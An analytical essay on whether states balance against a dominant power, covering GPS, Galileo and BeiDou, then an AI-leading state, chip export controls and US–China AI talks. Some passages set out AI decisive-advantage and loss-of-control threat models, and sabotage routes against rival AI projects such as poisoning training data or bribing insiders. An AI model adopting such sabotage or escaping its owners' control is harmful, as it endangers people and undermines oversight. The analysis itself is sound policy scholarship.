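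The claim also conflicts with *GPS versus Galileo*, which says Washington had never withdrawn GPS signals in a crisis. That is an American military source, and it does not rule out jamming by American ships nearby. But if the Air Force had switched off the satellites' signals over Taiwan, ships and aircraft across much of East Asia should have noticed. The missiles may have malfunctioned, or the Chinese may have had trouble with their own tracking equipment.

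BeiDou was in any case older than the crisis. Chinese engineers proposed a navigation system in the 1980s, and the government approved the project in 1994. Chen tells a different origin story, in which the United States jammed the GPS receiver of a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*. American forces had followed the ship in 1993 because they wrongly suspected it was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. That story fits the dates better, but it is also hard to confirm.

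BeiDou makes sense even if neither story is true. Chinese officers had watched American forces use GPS against Iraq in 1991, and they were buying ships and aircraft for a possible war over Taiwan. Any competent planner would have seen the danger of relying on the likely enemy's satellites. The crisis may well have made the project easier to fund.

### China's part in Galileo

In 2003, before it had a worldwide navigation system of its own, China agreed to join Europe's Galileo project and promised €200 million. Matias (2007) recounts in *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* that the United States objected to sharing technology that had military uses. Lewis expected little direct transfer of technology, but he warned that China had learned by taking part in earlier partnerships and would probably do so again.

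The Europeans kept China out of the encrypted service, and once the Union took over the funding in 2007, it reserved the main contracts for European companies. China's role faded. Meanwhile, China had announced plans to put some BeiDou signals on the frequencies planned for Galileo's encrypted service. eoPortal, a reference site on satellites, compares this to Europe's earlier dispute with the United States. The Europeans now faced the problem that had worried Wolfowitz, since they might not be able to jam the Chinese signal without jamming their own.

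China was probably interested in Galileo both as a cheap way to avoid depending on the United States and as a way to learn how to build a better BeiDou. Reliable access to an encrypted European signal would have reduced China's need to build a worldwide system itself, although no army would willingly depend on NATO members in a war with the United States.

BeiDou began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012, and China launched the last satellite of its global system in June 2020. China has not published full accounts, but press estimates put the cost at $9 billion or more. Washington reacted less strongly than it had to Galileo, perhaps because it had less influence over Beijing than over its allies. In 2017 the two governments agreed that their civilian signals should be compatible.

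### Does only BeiDou help forces that might fight the United States?

Taken literally, this claim is false, because GPS itself helps such forces. *GPS versus Galileo* cites reports that North Korea used GPS on its submarines, that China fitted it to fighter aircraft, and that Iran planned to put it in a drone. Anyone with a cheap receiver can use the open signals of GPS, Galileo or BeiDou.

The claim is true of control, however. The Chinese government can keep BeiDou working in a war with the United States, and it can reserve an encrypted signal for its own forces. The South China Morning Post goes too far when it says that Chinese missiles can now use the system without any fear of disruption, because all these signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground and can be jammed. According to *GPS versus Galileo*, a 100-watt jammer can block ordinary GPS receivers across 65 kilometres,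 but it has to be within about half a kilometre of a hardened military receiver to cause serious trouble. China no longer has to worry that Washington will switch off its navigation, but it still has to protect its receivers from jamming.

European forces could in principle use Galileo's encrypted signal against American ones. This would have sounded absurd until recently and is still very unlikely, but European soldiers did go to Greenland in January 2026 while an American president was demanding the island. They would have had a navigation system that Washington could not switch off. But when the Europeans signed the 2004 agreement, they accepted that American forces would be able to jam Galileo's encrypted signal without losing their own.

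BeiDou is therefore the only one of the three that amounts to hard balancing. But it also serves phones, trucks and fishing boats, and a country of China's size might have wanted its own system for civilian reasons alone. It is weak evidence that unipolarity provokes balancing, because the Soviet Union began its own system, GLONASS, for the same military reason in 1976, when there were two superpowers.

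### What copying took

The table compares how long the three programmes took with how long the United States took to build GPS. The Airbus figure is the American government's count of subsidised financing, and Europeans dispute that count.

| Programme | Go-ahead | Milestone | Years | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 1973 | Fully operational, 1995 | 22 | About $750 million a year to operate by 2004 |
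| Airbus | 1970 | More deliveries than Boeing, 2003 | 33 | About $18 billion, 1968–2006 |
| Galileo | 1999 | First worldwide service, 2016 | 17 | More than €10 billion, 2007–20 |
| BeiDou | 1994 | Worldwide system complete, 2020 | 26 | $9 billion or more (press estimates) |

Galileo took five years less than GPS and BeiDou took four years more, so copying saved little or no time. This is surprising, because satellite navigation was no longer new. Irving Lachow, an American analyst, warned in 1995 that private companies could build such a system, and *GPS versus Galileo* concludes that the main obstacle was money. Satellite navigation was also much easier to copy than the combat aircraft that China has struggled to match. Europe lost most of its time to arguments over who would pay and which countries would get the work, while China built two smaller systems before its worldwide one.

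The sums were modest for governments. Ten billion euros over fourteen years is less than Germany now spends on its armed forces in two months. But private investors would not have funded any of the three projects on the same terms. Airbus had years of poor sales, Galileo lost its private backers, and BeiDou had to compete with GPS, which is free. All three needed governments that would keep paying after the first forecasts proved wrong.

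They also benefited because the United States upgraded GPS slowly. GPS satellites lasted longer than their designers expected, and because the Air Force replaced them only when they failed, old technology stayed in orbit. The Europeans thought they had four or five years before the next generation, GPS III, which was expected in 2012. Galileo missed that deadline by four years, but the first GPS III satellite was not launched until December 2018. A government that wants its own advanced chips or AI models cannot count on having that much time.

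## Would these explanations hold for a state that leads in AI?

If one state built AI systems far better than anyone else's and stayed ahead long enough to use them, the record since 1991 might be a poor guide to how other states would respond. American primacy never left Russia or China defenceless, but some writers think AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt this is possible but point out that governments might act on the fear of it anyway.

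### How far behind are the followers?

The best-measured gap in AI is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It equates this gap, on its index of general capability, with the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

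*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the hacking skills of two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, the stronger one, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. A lag of only a few months is consistent with that judgment because closed models improved unusually fast in the spring of 2026.

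| Source | Who trails whom | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models behind closed ones | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open models behind closed ones | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models behind closed ones | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models behind American ones | General capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

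These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Companies also use new models internally before they release them, so comparing release dates can understate a lead.

### What a four-month lag could mean

A lag in months measures how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. It does not measure how much better the leader's systems are in the meantime, which depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every d months, a leader that is t months ahead is more capable by a factor of

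2^(t/d).

The same lag leaves a follower much weaker when capability grows faster. With a four-month lag, the leader is twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a lead of four to seven months means the leading models can complete cyber tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the trailing models can. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months, so even specialists have had trouble tracking the pace.

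AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems took over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects this to make even a small lead impossible to close. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses a tenfold acceleration, which would compress a decade of progress into a year. A state four months behind would then trail by what used to be 40 months of progress.

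A factor of 16 on such a measure still would not give the leader 16 times the national power, because a system that can complete longer tasks does not by itself produce ships, missiles or trained soldiers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' argument that brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. National power also depends on industry and on the number of chips available to run a model. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American and Chinese models differ by only 2.7 percent in performance, and that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. A country with slightly worse models and many more factories might turn AI into weapons sooner.

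AI may also be easier to copy than combat aircraft were, because a trained model is a set of files that a spy can steal or a company can publish. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The advanced chips that run the models are much harder to copy. Wohlforth's argument that others could not offset the American lead would therefore apply to AI only if the leader could keep its models secret, keep rivals short of chips, or improve its models faster than rivals could steal them.

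### Opposing a leader that is still rising

Layne's distinction between a rising leader and an established one matters here, because other governments would probably notice a state pulling ahead in AI before its lead was established. They would still have their own armed forces, and they could attack the data centres and chip factories that the leader's project depended on.

A growing lead in AI could provoke resistance that a larger but stable one would not. In 1999, French or Chinese officials could expect the next year to look much like the last, so they had little to lose by waiting. Officials who expected to be helpless in two years would have good reason to act now. If the leading state reached a decisive strategic advantage, resistance would become pointless, as Wohlforth argued it was in the 1990s.

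The answer also depends on which state leads. An American lead in AI would add to a primacy that other states have lived with since 1991, and many of them host American troops by choice. China is a rising land power with Japan, India and Russia as neighbours, and if it led, the United States would have strong reason to organise them against it.

### What oceans are worth against software

Mearsheimer's argument about water applies to armies, which have to land, but not to attacks over computer networks. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Distance would not protect Germany or Japan from such a weapon.

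Levy and Thompson think governments fear occupation most, and a state leading in AI would still need troops or local allies to take control of another country. It could use AI to coerce a distant state by attacking its power grid, or to try to turn its voters against their government. There is little good evidence about what AI can do to a well-defended network, and AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders. The oceans would probably protect other states less well than before from American coercion, but about as well from American conquest.

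Distance would protect a state that leads in AI less than it has protected the United States. Since 1945, the United States has fought its wars with its own factories out of its enemies' reach, but hackers anywhere could attack an AI leader's data centres. Geography would still matter in some ways. Japan would still be next to China, so it would still want American help.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

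Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A leader with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue opponents by non-nuclear means but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a leader with a "strategic monopoly" would not. They suggest AI might reveal hidden submarines by making the sea "transparent", locate mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive a first strike.

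If AI did this, nuclear weapons would no longer explain why other powers stay calm, and Monteiro's theory would imply that they would react quickly and strongly.

However, the technical demands are severe. Patell and Guest point out that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting many difficult conditions at once. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that rivals could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) would struggle to overcome.

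An extension of the earlier arithmetic shows how hard the task is. Suppose that a state has n warheads ready to launch, that a first strike destroys each with probability k, and that missile defence stops each survivor with probability m. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is

1 − [1 − (1 − k)(1 − m)]ⁿ.

China has about 600 warheads. Against that many, a first strike that is 99 percent effective and a defence that is 90 percent effective would still leave a 45 percent chance that at least one gets through. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the defence would have to stop about 99.8 percent of the surviving warheads. China keeps few of its warheads ready to launch, but it could ready more of them and build others.

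This calculation is weak because it assumes that warheads fail independently of one another. A cyberattack that disabled China's whole command system, or a sensor that found all its launchers, would affect every warhead at once. AI seems more likely to threaten deterrence through such a common failure than through steadily better interceptors. The threatened state would also have trouble judging how vulnerable it was. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

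### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before any such weapon existed. They think the expectation of sabotage should deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

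A rival would start with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt a model's training data or bribe an insider to damage the model. If that failed, it could openly attack the software that runs a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building one above ground and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop hackers or insiders.

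To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say clearly what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also suggest an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. That precedent is discouraging because the United States left the treaty in 2002 to build such defences.

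Sabotage differs from balancing in that it reduces the leader's strength instead of adding to the saboteur's own. It is much quicker than balancing if it works, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

Sabotaging a leading state's AI programme may be technically difficult. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a major programme. They note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that better algorithms may eventually let developers use widely available hardware, which would leave fewer obvious targets. The leader would also have the best AI for defending its networks, so the threat of sabotage might be least effective when its lead was largest.

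Attacking a rival's AI project is strategically difficult because a government would have to act on a forecast. A state launches nuclear retaliation after it has been attacked, but a training run looks much the same whether it will produce a better office assistant or a superweapon. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity", though they do not rule it out.

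Past cases support their doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became too strong, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, though it bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Covert sabotage is more plausible than missile strikes, and a short delay might be enough. If the lead is only four months, delaying the leader by four months would let its rivals catch up. Rivals would have the strongest reason to try this if the leader were improving so fast that four months of progress would be decisive, but they would also have the least time to succeed.

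### What would make a promise of restraint credible?

A leader could try to remove the motive for sabotage. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states, even if it could. Adversaries might doubt such a promise because AI may make the leader too powerful to care about the penalties that restrain it now, and because its government or aims may change. The second reason is Waltz and Layne's old objection, and the loss of European trust since January 2025 shows that it is serious.

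The credibility of a promise depends on when the leader would pay for breaking it. Suppose that a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would gain G by attacking. Money it has already spent on looking peaceful is gone whatever it does next, so an aggressive government would happily spend it to buy time. A penalty C that falls only on a government that breaks its word restrains it if

C > G.

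But G could be enormous. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China, and a country that AI had made far richer might easily pay a fine that looks ruinous today.

Patell and Guest discuss many measures, including these:

- Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and narrow the exceptions for covert action.
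- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise.

The measures easiest to adopt would reassure adversaries least. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and China could not easily verify that America had no secret system. Congress has also had trouble controlling the use of force. The Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran. An earlier bill on war powers covered only operations lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might not last that long. Chips held abroad would impose a real penalty, although a strong enough leader might take them back. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today.

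They still think modest measures could help. An adversary would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would get one, and whether it would use it to destroy other states, so the adversary may need only a little reassurance.

Some American statements have had the opposite effect. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) cites this as a reason for China and Russia to worry. Such essays are public, so planners in Beijing can read them, just as Germans, Japanese and Indians could read the Pentagon draft leaked in 1992.

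A leading state's promise of restraint would not protect other states from an AI system that escaped its owner's control. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the third danger of an AI race, after defeat and war. A government that believed the danger was real would have reason to stop the leader's project even if it trusted the leader completely.

### Dependence on the leader's models

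Other countries' companies and ministries may come to rely on the leader's AI as banks rely on SWIFT. The owner of a closed model could cut off a customer, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and might also be able to see what the customer asks, which they call the panopticon effect.

How strongly this deters resistance depends on how much a state would lose if the leader cut it off. Open models limit that loss. AISI notes that users can run them without sending data to the developer, and that the developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies. They are also cheap. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with either of two closed American models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

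A state that loses access to the leader's model would suffer but could carry on if the best open model were half as capable, whereas the loss could be crippling if the open model were only a sixteenth as capable. Dependence would therefore deter resistance more as the lead grew, unless the leader cut off friendly states too, giving them all a reason to find substitutes. Relying on open models would not make a state fully independent, because it would need its own supply of chips to run them and someone else could still control the supply of new models. Both of the models AISI tested came from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing new ones.

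Economic ties might restrain the leader less than they do now. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could turn capital into labour, so a country's strength would depend more on its chips and less on its workers. Such a leader would need foreign workers and suppliers less. It would still need chips, and a large share of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan.

### Could governments react in time?

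Schweller's theory of underbalancing might explain more about a large lead in AI than it did about Germany after 1991, because leaders could disagree about whether a real danger existed. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They add that this complacency makes preventive war less likely.

The usual responses are also slow. Galileo took 17 years. If AI capability doubled every four months, a government that needed only three years to agree on a programme, find the money and build data centres would start nine doublings behind.

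Domestic obstacles would slow some responses much more than others. A large arms programme needs taxes, recruits and usually a vote in parliament, whereas a cyberattack needs a few hundred specialists and a leader willing to authorise it. Short deadlines and divided politics would therefore both push governments towards covert action.

### When prevention replaces balancing

The table gives a judgement on how well each explanation for the lack of balancing since 1991 would apply to a large lead in AI.

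| Explanation | With a large lead in AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | Weaker while the lead is growing, stronger once it is secure | Rivals can still act before the leader has won |
| Distance | Weaker | Cyberattacks cross oceans easily, though armies still do not |
| Trust in the leader's intentions | Weaker, especially for adversaries | Today's penalties may not restrain a much stronger state |
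| Nuclear weapons | About the same, unless AI can disarm a large arsenal | A few surviving warheads are enough to deter |
| Economic dependence | Stronger if there is no good substitute | Losing access to the leader's models would cost more |
| Domestic politics | Stronger against rearmament, weaker against sabotage | Rearmament needs public support and covert action does not |

A state can balance in the ordinary way only if it can catch up, or make itself safe, before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. If it expects to be too late, it must either accept the leader's dominance or try to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence risks a great-power war unless rivals do not understand what is at stake, the leader keeps its project secret, or rivals think they can win the race themselves. The last exception reverses Wohlforth's reasoning by making a close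 race safer than a lopsided one, since a state that expects to win has no need to attack.

The choice can be put in numbers, which are purely illustrative. Let p be the chance that the leader will destroy a rival's independence, L the rival's loss if it does, r the chance that a preventive attack would stop it, and W the expected cost of the war that might follow. Attacking makes sense if

prL > W.

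Suppose L is 100, r is 50 percent and W is 20. The rival should then attack only if p is above 40 percent. Say it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the leader will then get one and a 60 percent chance that the leader would use it. In that case p is 15 percent and the rival should wait. If it saw clear signs that the leader's AI was rapidly improving itself, the first two chances might each rise to 90 percent, p would be about 49 percent, and it should attack. But if measures of restraint had reduced the last chance to 40 percent, p would be only about 32 percent and the rival should still wait, so even imperfect promises might prevent a war.

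The result depends heavily on W. If an attack would certainly bring nuclear retaliation, W would be as large as L and attacking would never make sense. But a government might attack if it persuaded itself that a limited attack would not escalate. Japan's leaders persuaded themselves of this in 1941, when they thought time was against them and attacked the United States.

Most second-tier powers would hardly consider attacking the leader's data centres. China and Russia could threaten American data centres and have nuclear weapons to deter retaliation. Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons and rely on an American security guarantee, so attacking would put them in far more danger than waiting. They could still use open models, pool their chips or ask for a share in the leader's technology.

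## How have governments responded to the American lead in AI?

Most governments have responded to the American lead in AI by buying American chips, paying for substitutes, or both. China has gone furthest with substitutes, while the Gulf monarchies have tied themselves most closely to American companies. A government's spending on chips and models is, on its own, weak evidence that it wants to offset American power. AI may become a very profitable industry, so the government could be funding it for the same reasons it funds car plants.

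### What Washington controls

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the best ones to China, but it has several times changed which chips it allows. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, then allowed them again in July. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain barred, though Trump has suggested that China could buy them in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

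Chinese companies could get around these controls by renting chips in another country. The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is far too few to train a leading model. Officials will review applications case by case, under the procedure described in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's strictness will depend on how they apply it.

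### Why China bought so few H200s

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". By May his department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the AI chip, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

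Slow licensing does not seem to be the main reason. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China as it tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both men had reason to play down sales that members of Congress disliked. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Bessent said no further restrictions were needed when Congress released details of approved sales that month. But Beijing also requires companies to get its permission before importing chips that Washington allows, so some may have wanted more H200s than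 they ordered.

Kessler was talking about only one kind of chip. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Over the same period, Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments rose by about 5 percent, so other suppliers' chips more than made up for the drop in Nvidia's.

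Counting chips overstates China's progress, because most Chinese chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese designers now supply over half of their home market but that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

### Did export controls create China's chip policy?

China wanted its own chips long before the United States restricted AI chip sales. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and the fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, mentions $532 billion of planned investment in AI computing over five years, but that figure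 comes from a minor trade site and probably mixes state and company money.

American controls probably sped the policy up by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign chips. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators agree that more restrictions would only push Chinese firms further towards self-sufficiency. Jensen Huang said much the same when he was Nvidia's chief executive, though he had a commercial interest in selling chips.

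This looks like economic prebalancing, since a country that makes its own chips could later build AI weapons without American permission. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese military had issued tenders for systems using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which is some evidence of a military motive. But IDC lists government agencies, internet companies and telecoms providers as the buyers of most of the Chinese chips, and China would want a large chip industry even if the United States were weak.

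Commercial aims explain China's restrictions on H200 purchases less well. Many governments protect new industries, but holding back computing power during an AI race is a damaging way to do it. Yet Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, lists looser American chip controls among Xi Jinping's main requests in September. China probably wants the newest chips but does not want its companies to depend on second-best ones that Washington could withdraw.

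### Rare earths and the limits of American controls

China has also found a quicker way to push back. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of the companies on its lists. Ten days later Beijing announced that foreign firms would need licences to sell many goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. By the end of October Trump and Xi had agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

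The threat seems to have had a lasting effect. Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had not added any Chinese company to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne reports that the department held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies because the administration wanted to avoid escalation.

Paul's newer definition of soft balancing includes economic sanctions, and China's rare-earth controls fit it reasonably well. They also restrained Washington more than French and German diplomacy did over Iraq. But China was responding to particular American restrictions, and it might have reacted the same way if a weaker country had imposed them. Washington also let the November rule take effect although Beijing had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, according to Head Topics.

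### Open models and China's new AI organisation

Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by a few months. Publishing them makes business sense because foreign customers may not want to send data to a Chinese company's servers, and a free model can win users from a paid American one.

The Chinese government has made the American lead in AI a diplomatic issue. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Also in July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September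 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as criticism of American chip controls.

If China keeps using the new organisation to make those controls look illegitimate, it is soft balancing. The other members may simply want cheap AI. Even American-based companies use Chinese models when they work better. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told the Council that it had used a Chinese model to defend itself against a cyberattack because the safeguards on closed American models got in the way. The organisation also cannot give Pakistan the advanced chips that Washington withholds.

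### European computers with American chips

The European Union's most substantial programme is EuroHPC, through which the Union and its members buy supercomputers. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", sites that give researchers and small companies access to computing power. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025, cost about €500 million and runs on some 24,000 Nvidia chips.

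In February 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The announcement was largely a statement of intent, because the fund relied on private investors and member governments for much of its money. If Europe built these centres soon, most of the chips would have to come from Nvidia or AMD, which are both American companies.

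European models also depend on American hardware. Mistral, a French company, is Europe's best-known developer, and the Dutch firm ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in September 2025. Mistral could free European ministries from relying on OpenAI or Anthropic, but the French data centre it had announced before that investment was to use 18,000 Nvidia chips.

Europe depends on American cloud services too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 percent of the European market, and European companies have about 15 percent. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. Such worries have given European governments a security reason to pay for local services, besides the hope of jobs and profits.

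European governments are hedging. They keep buying American technology but want alternatives in case Washington cuts them off. They could do much more to offset American power if they wanted to, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept those machines from China at Washington's urging, but has not used its control over them to threaten the United States.

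### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have chosen the American side more openly. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to draw five gigawatts of power eventually. G42, an Emirati company, is building the first part for OpenAI and other American firms. Humain, a Saudi state company, ordered large numbers of Nvidia chips the same week. In November 2025 the US government let each company buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and in July 2026 it loosened its export controls on the Emirates further.

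The Emirati AI company G42 had to reassure Washington by removing Huawei equipment from its systems and selling its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This is bandwagoning in Schweller's sense, since the Emirates joined the stronger side for gain and not because it had threatened them. Commercial aims explain most of this decision. The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy and a lot of capital, and they have long wanted to earn money from something besides oil. They also remain on good terms with China, which buys much of that oil.

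### Declarations and budgets among the middle powers

Several other governments have funded national programmes, though some of these rely on American technology. In 2024 Canada committed C$2 billion to AI computing, India approved about $1.2 billion for its AI programme over five years, and Japan announced more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by 2030. In August 2025 South Korea picked five teams to build national models with state help, and two months later Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, runs on Nvidia chips. Even Rapidus, the company Japan hopes will make advanced chips at home, uses technology from the American firm IBM.

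Joint projects have mostly remained proposals. Researchers have suggested that middle powers build a shared model, often calling the idea an "Airbus" or a "CERN" for AI, after Europe's joint aircraft maker and physics laboratory. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). His speech is unusually clear evidence of a motive for hedging, but not of any new computing capacity. Australia, Canada and India had agreed in November 2025 to cooperate on technology, including AI, but set aside no money for a common model. Europe spent years arguing over who would pay for its Galileo satellite navigation system, and a shared AI model would fall further behind with each year of such arguments.

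Some of the same governments have signed Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chains for AI that Washington launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. Signing is a mild form of bandwagoning, and it required little of these governments.

South-East Asian governments have less room than before to avoid choosing between America and China. Malaysia has earned money from both by welcoming data centres that run American chips for Chinese customers. The November rule will make this harder, because it requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that report on their use. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports, according to The Vanguard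 USA. Malaysia may have hoped to avoid harsher restrictions.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The first official AI talks of Trump's presidency followed in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. A few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

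The American and Chinese statements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Beijing used "AI". In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent later said that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

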